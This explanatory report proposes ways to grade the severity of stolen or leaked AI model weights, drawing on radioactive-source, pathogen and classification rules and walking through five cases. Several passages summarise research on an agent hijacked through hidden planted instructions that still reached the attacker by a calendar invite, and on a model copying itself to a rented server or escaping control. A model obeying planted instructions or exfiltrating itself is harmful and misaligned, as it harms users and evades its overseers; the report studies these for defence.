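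Estimates like these can be badly wrong. The experts gave AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues describe such figures as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies, and note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with good forecasting records do. Nobody has tested whether officials could produce reliable percentages immediately after a theft.

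### A standard form for security incidents

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, developed a reporting form for attacks on AI systems, which became the basis for a standard from the European body ETSI. They define an AI security incident as an event that affects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and leads to harm. These harms include breaches of intellectual property law, so the fresh theft should qualify on the first day, though because of the developer's commercial rights rather than what the thief could do to anyone else.

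The form has no severity score, though Bieringer and colleagues suggest that one could follow. It does have fields for the exact model, who had access to it, which security measures were in place and whether other systems might be at risk, all of which would help someone grade a theft.

The team began by calling twelve experts and then tried the form on real incidents. When three of them independently described the same five incidents, the overlap between their entries averaged 0.71, where 1 means identical. They disagreed most about harm. The overlap fell to about 0.55 when ChatGPT filled in the form.

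### Grading what an agent did

An AI agent can use software tools to take actions such as sending emails or deleting files. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades an agent by the worst action it completes. The grade depends on whether someone can reverse the action, whether it reaches beyond the user's own files and accounts, and whether it gives anyone new access.

| Level | Definition | Example |
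|---|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect | The agent refuses to copy the weights. |
| L1 | A security control blocked a harmful attempt | A firewall stops the upload. |
| L2 | Reversible, affects only the user | The agent makes a second copy inside the secure store. |
| L3 | Irreversible, affects only the user | It deletes the only backup. |
| L4 | Reaches another party or shared data | It uploads the weights to an outsider's server. |
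| L5 | Expands access | It gives the outsider a permanent login. |
| L6 | Two or more harmful actions of rising severity | It uploads the weights, then creates the login. |

Owiredu-Ashley tested the scale on 410 runs in a simulated office, where an attacker used hidden instructions to try to hijack the agent. In one comparison, removing the email tool cut the attack's success rate from 40% to 0% on the usual pass-or-fail measure. But in one run the agent still delivered the attacker's message by inviting the attacker to a calendar event. That run rated L4 on the new scale.

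A program assigned the levels by fixed rules, and three language models then graded 188 of the runs from plain descriptions. The models' agreement was 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but all three scored every L6 run as L4 because they missed that a later action had made things worse. There were few L6 runs, but a language model grading weight thefts might similarly overlook a sale after the copying.

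A person carried out the fresh theft, so the scale doesn't strictly apply. If an agent had copied the weights on an attacker's instructions, the upload would be L4. Sending the attacker a harmless file would also be L4, because the file's content doesn't affect the grade. The order of the levels also fits weights poorly. The outsider's login gets L5 although the developer can cancel it in a minute, while the upload is permanent and gets only L4. The program counts only actions that serve an attacker's planted goal, so it would have to be changed to grade a model that copied itself unprompted.

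### Plotting severity against persistence

A graph with two axes could, in principle, separate how bad an event is from how long it lasts. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research drew such a graph for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to plot.

Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to stop the harm from continuing. That differs from irreversibility, because people may be able to stop a harm without being able to undo it. Stix and colleagues sort events into three degrees:

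- Deviation causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

They had no separate measurements for the two axes, so they used an estimate of each scenario's economic cost for both. The position on either axis is

100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

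where 5.5 × 10¹⁴ dollars, or $550 trillion, is the cost assigned to the top of the scale. The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, or 62 points. It comes from a threshold that the American government used for national-level cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation.

Theft by a person isn't a loss of control in this sense, but self-exfiltration could be. If a model copied itself to a rented server and the only cost so far was $50,000 for investigators, the event would score 32 on both axes. It would therefore be a Deviation, the degree for events that are easy to contain, even if nobody could find the copy. Because each event gets the same number on both axes, all events lie on one diagonal line, and the graph has no place for a loss that has cost little so far but is permanent. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can differ and invite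 others to improve the method. Their graph would suit a weight theft much better with a separate estimate of persistence.

### Radioactive sources: a grade before the theft

Hospitals and factories use sealed radioactive sources to treat cancer, sterilise equipment and inspect welds. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sorts these sources into five categories by how dangerous they would be if no one controlled them. The category depends mainly on the ratio A/D. A is the source's activity, the number of atoms that decay each second. D is the activity at which an uncontrolled source of that material could kill or permanently injure someone.

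| Category | A/D | Danger to someone close to the unshielded source | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Probably fatal within minutes to an hour | Radiotherapy machines |
| 2 | 10 to below 1,000 | Possibly fatal within hours to days | Inspecting welds |
| 3 | 1 to below 10 | Possibly fatal within days to weeks, but unlikely | Some industrial gauges |
| 4 | 0.01 to below 1 | Permanent injury unlikely | Thickness gauges |
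| 5 | Below 0.01 | No permanent injury | Some small medical implants |

On 2 December 2013 thieves near Mexico City stole a truck that was carrying an old radiotherapy source. It contained cobalt-60 with an activity of about 111 terabecquerels (111 trillion decays per second). D for cobalt-60 is 0.03 terabecquerels, so

A/D = 111 ÷ 0.03 = 3,700

which puts the source in Category 1. Officials could work this out without knowing who the thieves were or what they wanted. They may have wanted only the truck. Searchers found the source two days later, outside its protective container, and nobody died.

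A grade assigned before a theft can also determine whom to notify. Under US rules, a company that discovers the theft of a Category 1 or 2 quantity of radioactive material must tell the local police immediately and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within four hours, even if nobody has fallen ill.

AI models have no equivalent of D. The developers' capability thresholds come closest, but they rely on tests and expert judgement, and nobody can express a model's hacking skill as a multiple of a dangerous amount.

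The comparison also fails after the theft. A radioactive source is in one place, gives off detectable radiation, and stops being a danger to the public once it is back in guarded storage. It also decays at a known rate. Cobalt-60 loses half its activity every 5.3 years, so the Mexican source would drop to Category 2 after about ten years and below Category 3 after about 62. A stolen model loses its advantage much faster, but only because other people release better models, and nobody can predict from the stolen weights when that will happen.

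A stolen radioactive source is worse than stolen model weights in one respect, because it can kill people who don't know what it is, while weights do nothing until somebody runs them. In September 1987 two men took a radiotherapy source from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, without knowing what it was. A scrapyard owner's family and neighbours handled the glowing powder inside, and four people died.

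### Pathogens: immediate notice, even after recovery

The United States keeps a list of "select agents", germs and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. A laboratory that discovers a theft or loss of one must notify the federal select agent programme immediately and tell a law enforcement agency. It must then send a fuller written report within seven days. The laboratory must report the incident even if it has already recovered the sample and no one has been hurt.

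This rule would cover a recent theft of model weights if weights were on such a list. But it hardly grades the loss, because every theft or loss of a listed agent requires immediate notice, even though a higher tier of agents has stricter security rules.

Immediate reporting hasn't overwhelmed the programme. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps to run it, received 88 reports of losses from 2004 to 2010, about one a month. Investigators confirmed only one loss, a shipment that went missing in transit, and no thefts. Most reports were false alarms, often caused by poor records, but there were few enough for investigators to check them all.

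Pathogens resemble model weights more closely than radioactive sources do, because a thief can grow a large amount from a tiny sample. He may need only a drop from a tube, so counting the tubes wouldn't reveal the theft. Returning the sample doesn't prove that he kept nothing, which may be why laboratories must report even recovered samples.

But growing a pathogen takes suitable equipment and skill, the result may differ from the original, and careless handling can kill the thief, whereas copying a weights file takes one command and produces an exact duplicate. A pathogen can also keep spreading from person to person even when everyone involved wants it to stop. It has no exposure window, because it stays just as dangerous after another laboratory publishes a more dangerous one.

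The law works partly because the government knows where the listed agents are. Laboratories must register, keep inventories and submit staff for security checks. Without a similar register, a notification rule for weights would depend on developers to recognise which of their models it covered.

### Secrecy levels: the damage an official expects

American secrecy levels grade information by the damage its disclosure could cause. Under an executive order from 2009, information is Confidential if officials could reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The official who sets the level must be able to identify or describe the damage. A stolen file's level is the same whether or not the thief uses it.

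Under this approach, the fresh theft could get the highest grade immediately, provided an official had already assessed the model. The levels can't normally apply to a private developer's weights, because the order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A company could still use the same approach for its own files.

No measurement separates "serious" from "exceptionally grave" damage, so two careful officials can disagree. Officials also tend to choose a level that is too high. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told Congress that perhaps half of classified information was overclassified. Officials may lose their jobs for revealing something harmful but rarely face any penalty for hiding something harmless. The order requires the lower level when there is significant doubt, but this rule has apparently done little to prevent overclassification.

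An AI developer has different incentives. It might rate a model as very dangerous when it wants to justify a limited release, but after a theft a high rating could bring bad publicity, an investigation and lawsuits. The developer would find it harder to play down a rating made before the theft.

Secrecy levels also adjust poorly to events. Officials must set a date or event for declassification, but a leak doesn't declassify a document, so it can remain Top Secret after newspapers have printed it. This can make sense for a government that doesn't want to confirm a leak. But keeping weights at the highest grade after anyone could download a better model would be misleading.

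### Harm and hazard can point in opposite directions

Suppose police slowly trace ransoms to the stolen model. The amounts are invented, and the harm grades use the financial levels from the study by Saeri and colleagues.

| Day | What people know | Grade by realised harm | Grade by hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Investigators have cost $50,000 | Minor | High |
| 90 | Victims have paid $40 million in ransoms | Substantial | High |
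| 200 | Ransoms total $300 million, and an open model now matches the stolen one in every dangerous skill | Severe | Low |

The harm grade peaks when most chances to prevent damage have passed. If nobody traced the ransoms to the stolen model, the theft would stay graded Minor permanently.

Grading by realised harm is still better for some purposes. An insurer or a court needs to know what happened, and an accountant can check a $40 million payment. A history of thefts graded only by hazard would show how dangerous each one had looked at first, but not which ones hurt anybody.

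Hazard grades are available on the first day, but they can be too high because they rate only the item. They leave out who holds it, how likely the holder is to use it and how well other people can defend themselves. A Category 1 source has the same A/D ratio at the bottom of a locked shaft as in a playground, and a model has the same abilities whether the thief has 10,000 chips or none. A grade can also be too low if the tests miss a dangerous skill, and it will stay too low until somebody uses that skill.

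A separate IAEA scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, combines both approaches and runs from 1 to 7. The loss or theft of a highly radioactive source is an example of level 3, even if it harms nobody. The accident in Goiânia, where people died, is at level 5. Officials can therefore give a serious grade at once and raise it if people are hurt. For a stolen frontier model, a starting grade of 3 might be too low, because one lost source threatens mainly the people near it, while a copied model can help its holder attack people anywhere.

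## How could a weight compromise be graded in practice?

No published scale appears to grade thefts or leaks of model weights from mildest to worst. But several guides to AI incidents mention stolen weights, and a usable scale could borrow from them.

### What have others proposed?

The closest proposal is a test for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) put each incident through eight questions and sort it into one of three outcomes: escalate, alert or discard. An alert means sharing information or offering help. Three kinds of event go straight to "escalate", even without confirmed harm: exfiltration of model weights, AI help with weapons of mass destruction, and a developer's loss of control over its model. The rule follows the World Health Organization's requirement that countries report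 even a single case of smallpox.

Gomez and colleagues think early escalation is justified if there is little time to intervene, severe and permanent harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Weight thefts usually meet the last condition. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that a developer who detects the theft of its weights is unlikely to see what happens next.

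This proposal treats all weight thefts alike, so the theft of a weak, outdated model would get the same result as the theft of GPT-6 Astra. The opening question also works poorly for thefts by people, because it excludes any incident that AI did not help to cause. If a spy copies the weights with a stolen password, a strict reader could exclude the theft before reaching the rule about weights. The European Code's five-day deadline has a similar problem. Gomez and colleagues tried their questions on ten incidents, including a spying campaign that used Claude and a flood of fake sexual images, but none was a weight theft.

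OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from a non-profit foundation for software security, does have a severity scale. A team scores an incident from 1 to 4 on each of five kinds of impact, and the highest score becomes the overall severity. An incident with a 2 for lost function and a 4 for lost data is Critical, whereas an average could hide the 4, as in the CISA example. But OWASP designed its sample deadlines for broken services. Under these, a company should contain a Critical incident within 15 minutes, remove the cause within four hours and restore the service within eight. After a theft, a developer could meet all three deadlines while the thief still had the model.

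The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, lists model theft as a type of incident in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), but its example is someone reverse engineering a chatbot to imitate it, which is closer to distillation. The coalition tells teams to sort incidents by severity and "blast radius" (how far the damage reaches), but leaves the criteria for severity to each organisation's playbooks. None of its six sample playbooks is about stolen weights. NIST's slides, *AI incident response sketching problem space*, also include model theft as an example of a security incident.

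METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy for an imaginary AI developer. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, took most of the section on incidents from the European Code, including the five-day deadline for weights. The sample is more useful for measuring hazard, because it puts a model in a higher risk tier for hacking if the model succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A team could check this before a theft. In a revision dated November 2025, METR added that it did not consider the sample to be state of the art or good enough to make the risks acceptable.

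Some developers have levels that mention weight theft, but these grade how well the weights are protected rather than the theft itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the levels used by G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. These levels require stronger security as models become more capable.

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had thresholds for escalating AI safety incidents, but did not say what they were. Z.ai said it had a written emergency plan with a threshold, a named commander and government contacts. The companies may have published more since, partly because California now requires large developers to publish safety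 frameworks. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that industry frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and no clear threshold for an emergency response when a model escapes control.

### An illustrative grade

The illustrative grade described here runs from 1 to 5 and depends on four inputs. Nobody has adopted or tested it, and other choices of levels would be reasonable.

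The most important input is hazard beyond what is openly available:

- Little: an open model is at least as good in every dangerous skill.
- Moderate: the stolen model is better in some dangerous skill, but not by enough to help a capable attacker much.
- High: it could help an attacker significantly more than any open model could.
- Critical: it passes a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, and no open model does.

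The team also checks whether the copy is complete and usable. A small fragment, or an encrypted file without its key, counts as contained as long as the thief can't use it. The team then grades the spread of working copies as contained, with one holder, with several holders or public. Finally, it records its confidence in these facts as suspected, probable or confirmed.

| Hazard beyond open models | Contained | One holder | Several holders | Public |
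|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Critical | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

If anyone can download an equally dangerous model, it makes little difference who has the stolen one, so the top row stays at 1. In the bottom row, even a contained copy gets a 2 because the thief may find the key later, and the grade jumps to 4 when the first working copy leaves the developer's control.

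The table uses only the model's most dangerous skill, so a model that is High in both hacking and biology gets the same grade as one that is High in hacking alone. Gomez and colleagues had the same problem with their own severity scale. Two of their incidents reached level 3 in several kinds of harm but level 4 in none, although regulators had clearly treated them as severe. An official who knew that a stolen model was High in three skills could reasonably raise the grade by one level and write down why.

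The team reports irreversibility and the recovery clocks outside the table, beside the grade, because a single figure would hide the differences between them. Gomez and colleagues also assess irreversibility separately by asking whether people can contain the event, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society.

### Grading before the facts are in

On the first day, the team should give the theft the worst grade that is still plausible. "Plausible" needs a definition, or a nervous official could always imagine Level 5. One possible rule is to choose the highest level *g* for which the chance of that level or a worse one is at least 10%:

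G = max { g : P(level ≥ g) ≥ 10% }

Suppose a developer finds an unexplained login on a server that holds a model with Critical hazard. The team thinks there is a 70% chance that no working copy left the developer's systems (Level 2), a 24% chance that one thief has a working copy (Level 4), and a 6% chance that several people do (Level 5). The provisional grade is Level 4, suspected, because the chance of Level 4 or worse is 30%, while the chance of Level 5 is below 10%. Weighting the levels by probability would give an average of about 2.7, which matches none of the three possibilities.

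Two days later, network records show that the server sent out only three gigabytes that week, while the weights take up two terabytes. If the team trusts the records, it may lower its estimate of the chance of a working copy to 4%, and the grade falls to Level 2.

The 10% cut-off is a choice about how many false alarms to accept. With a cut-off of 5%, the same theft would have started at Level 5.

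The team should review the grade after 24 hours, 72 hours and seven days, and then every four weeks until the hazard is Little. It should also review the grade immediately if the model appears for sale, a key goes missing or a comparable open model comes out. The team should lower the grade only when it has evidence for a lower one, and a week without visible activity isn't enough, since a careful spy would also avoid being noticed.

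### Five cases

The cases below use the same table. LLaMA's leak really happened, and the other four are invented.

| Case | Hazard | Spread | Grade | One change | New grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Moderate | Public | 3 | An equally good open model already exists | 1 |
| Encrypted copy without its key | Critical | Contained | 2 | An unexplained login to the system that holds the key | 4 |
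| Insider's copy, seized before transfer | High | Contained | 2 | Police find the drive at her home the next day | 3 |
| Theft by a state | Critical | One holder | 4 | The thief is a criminal group | 5 |
| The same model, posted online | Critical | Public | 5 | The website deletes it after three hours | 5 |

**The LLaMA leak.** LLaMA was better than the open models of early 2023, but no large developer had yet published thresholds for dangerous skills, so officials would have had to guess its hazard. A hazard rating of Moderate seems fair, given the senators' worries about fraud and malware. Anyone could download a complete, working copy, and Meta could confirm that the files were real, so the grade is Level 3. That looks high in hindsight, given the lack of documented harm. With a comparable open model already available, the hazard would have been Little and the grade Level 1. Meta released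 such a model, Llama 2, in July 2023, so the grade would have dropped two levels at the next review, even though the leaked copies were all still out there.

Suppose the backup drive stolen in the earlier burglary example holds an encrypted model with Critical hacking ability. The key is safe, so the copy counts as contained and the theft is Level 2. The developer can also encrypt its other backups with a new key and destroy the old one, so that a later break-in could not give the burglars the key to the stolen drive. Now suppose the developer finds an unexplained login to the key system in the logs from the night before the burglary. If the team estimates a 20% chance that the burglars have the key, the grade rises to Level 4, and destroying the key would no longer help.

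In a hypothetical insider theft, an engineer about to join a rival copies the complete weights of a High-hazard model to a portable drive. An alarm goes off, and guards take the drive before she leaves the room. Her computer's records show no other transfer, so the grade is Level 2. If police instead found the drive at her home the next morning, she would have had all night to copy it. The team might then estimate a 30% chance that she made a second copy, which would make the theft Level 3 until someone can examine her other devices.

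Suppose a state intelligence agency copies the complete weights of a model that can hack as well as Astra. Investigators recognise the agency's tools, so the team records the facts as probable. The grade is Level 4 because only one party holds the stolen weights. It would be higher if the agency were likely to share the model, but *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* suggests that a state probably wouldn't publish stolen weights. Publishing them would reveal the theft, which would harm the state diplomatically, and developers might then improve their security and make the next theft harder.

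If the thief is a criminal group, the team might estimate a 25% chance that the group has already sold copies, so the grade rises to Level 5. This result is questionable because a state with a large data centre could do more damage with one copy than a small gang could. The grade leaves out the thief's resources and intentions because the team often can't establish them in the first few days. Gomez and colleagues left out intent partly for the same reason. Once the thief's identity is clear, it should appear in the report beside the grade.

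A month later, somebody posts what appears to be the same model on a file-sharing site. The developer needs to find out whether the file is real before it announces anything. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a hidden behaviour into a model in advance and later look for it in a suspicious copy. If the file is real, the grade is Level 5. It stays there even if the site deletes the file after three hours, because 200 people have already downloaded it, and a Critical model with several holders is also graded Level 5.

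As with the exposure window, the leaked model itself doesn't count as openly available. Otherwise the worst case in the table would be graded Level 1.

The grade leaves out what each developer can get back, which the team would report like this:

| Case | Secrecy | Cleaning up | Replacing the model | Exposure window | Strengthening defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Lost for good | No break-in to clean up | No paying users to move | At most 137 days | Unknown |
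| Encrypted copy | Kept if the key is safe | Days | Not needed | Not yet relevant | Not yet needed |
| Insider | Restored the same evening | Days | Not needed | Closed when guards took the drive | Not needed |
| State | Lost unless someone can account for every copy | Weeks to months | Days, if an older model will do | Four to seven months, perhaps longer | Weeks for each software flaw |
| Public posting | Lost for good | Already under way | Finished after the theft | Until a different open model catches up | Weeks for each flaw, but against many more attackers |

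The LLaMA leak and the public posting have the same entry for secrecy, although their grades are two levels apart.

### Who should hear, and how soon?

A grade is useful only if each level leads to different actions. The table is again an illustration, and legal deadlines apply as well. Each level includes the steps and recipients of the levels above it in the table.

| Level | What the developer does | Whom it tells |
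|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closes the way in and checks for memorised personal data | Its own security staff, and customers if an outsider has a working copy of a model they still use |
| 2 | Puts a senior manager in charge and rechecks keys, drives and logs | The government, in a short confidential report within a day |
| 3 | Brings in outside investigators and replaces the model | Other developers, all customers, and the makers of software at special risk |
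| 4 | Works day and night, and gives trusted defenders access to the model | Cloud companies and likely targets such as hospitals and power companies; the public once the most urgent repairs are out |
| 5 | Hands coordination to the government | The public, at once if the weights are already online |

Only a government can ask its intelligence services who has the model, or compare the theft with break-ins at other companies. It can also warn hospitals that have never dealt with the developer. But if the developer tells the government too early, a mistaken suspicion about a foreign state could start a diplomatic quarrel. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends contacting the other country through a pre-agreed technical channel before anybody blames it in public. In its first report, the developer should therefore separate what it has seen from its guess about the thief.

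The same intruder may already be inside another developer's network, and a description of the intruder's methods could help its staff detect the breach. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information on threats such as unauthorised access to their models. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement in practice, and saw no public sign that xAI shared such information. A developer that tells its rivals too early may reveal commercial secrets or alert an intruder who is reading their email. It can reduce both risks by sharing the intruder's methods over a secure channel without naming the model.

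Software defenders need early warning of a theft because repairs take weeks. Browser makers can use the original model to look for the flaws that the thief's copy is likely to find, and cloud companies can check for customers running an unfamiliar large model on rented chips. A warning to several hundred companies will probably leak, so it makes sense to begin with the few whose products run on the most computers. If the alarm turns out to be false, the weeks they spent finding real flaws in their own software will still have been of some use.

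Customers who are told about a compromise can limit what their AI agents are allowed to do until the developer replaces the model. But a notice to thousands of customers is in effect a public announcement, and it helps them less if they have no other model to use. The developer can often move customers to a different model first and explain afterwards. Delaying the explanation is no longer defensible once there are signs that someone is attacking them, or if replacing the model will take weeks.

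The public can't do much with the news that a spy agency has a copy of a model, but people do have an interest in knowing that a company lost something dangerous. Voters and journalists can also press for better security. But an early announcement could alert the thief that the developer has noticed, and after a leak it could prompt more people to look for the file. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* says that secrecy should rest on a specific risk and be open to later review. A developer could apply this by recording its reason for silence with an expiry date, such as "until the browser makers have released their fixes, and no later than 30 April".

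### Objections to grading

Some people will object that numbers make guesses look like measurements. Rating a hazard High rather than Moderate is a matter of judgement, and so is putting the chance that burglars have a key at 20%. Gomez and colleagues concede that severity scales involve value judgements and suit easily counted harms, such as deaths and property damage, better than diffuse ones.

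The team still has to make these judgements to assign a grade, but it has to make them one at a time, where somebody else can challenge them. The grade is also fairly stable. Of the 24 ways to mistake one box in the grading table for the box next to it, 21 change the grade by at most one level and the other three change it by two. That is accurate enough for deciding whom to call, but not for setting a fine or an insurance payment.

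A more practical worry is that every theft will get the highest grade. *AI Model Theft*, a playbook for security teams, rates all such incidents "Critical". Its triggers include unusually heavy traffic to a model, so a customer's badly written program could set off the same alarm as the theft of the complete weights. A rule that favours the worst plausible case also tends to raise grades.

The 10% cut-off and the fixed reviews limit this problem. Only one of the five cases starts at Level 5, and two start at Level 2 even though both models are dangerous. But the objection may become stronger. OpenAI's newest model is already Critical for hacking, and if its competitors' models reach that level too, most complete thefts from leading developers will start at Level 4 or 5. Gomez and colleagues describe the same problem with harms that never stop, where escalation loses its meaning if a condition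 for it is always true. The thresholds would then need another row for models that are far more dangerous than Astra. Until then, a high grade for the theft of such a model would be correct.

The complaint that reporting rules reward companies for not looking is harder to answer. A developer that never checks its logs won't discover a theft, so it won't have to report one. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because developers see most AI dangers first and have the least incentive to report them, but a mandatory rule still depends on someone noticing the theft.

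The grade itself could give developers some reason to keep good logs. If a developer suspects a theft, complete logs can show that no large file left its network, which lowers the grade to Level 2. Without them, the developer can't rule out a copy, so the grade stays at Level 4 and it has to keep warning people. This incentive depends on someone noticing an intruder. For thefts that nobody notices, governments would have to require logs and let outsiders inspect them. They could also accept reports from cloud companies and employees, and punish a company for concealing a theft but not for reporting one. Aviation has long investigated near-accidents without assigning blame, so that people have less reason to hide them. However, a near-collision usually has witnesses on both aircraft, while the silent copying of weights may have none.

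Finally, notices can help attackers. A thief who learns that the developer has detected the theft may delete evidence, move his copy or sell it quickly. Other criminals may try to break in the same way, or look for the seller.

A warning is worth sending if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm it is likely to cause. In the earlier hospital example, warnings and better defences from day 10 saved €55 million. Suppose a thief who hears of the warning might sell the model, adding €200 million of harm. The warning is worth sending if its chance of causing a sale is below 27.5% (55 ÷ 200). These amounts are invented, and a real team would have only rough guesses. But the calculation shows why a developer should send a quiet notice to a few software makers before issuing a press release. The notice may prevent much of the same harm, with a much smaller chance of reaching the thief.

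The details in the notice also affect the risk. A hospital needs to know which kinds of attack to expect and which patches to install first. The developer can leave out which server the thief entered and how it found the thief until it has fixed the vulnerability, since the hospital needs neither detail. After a public leak, there is much less to protect because attackers can already find the file, and further delay mostly keeps the news from the people they might attack.
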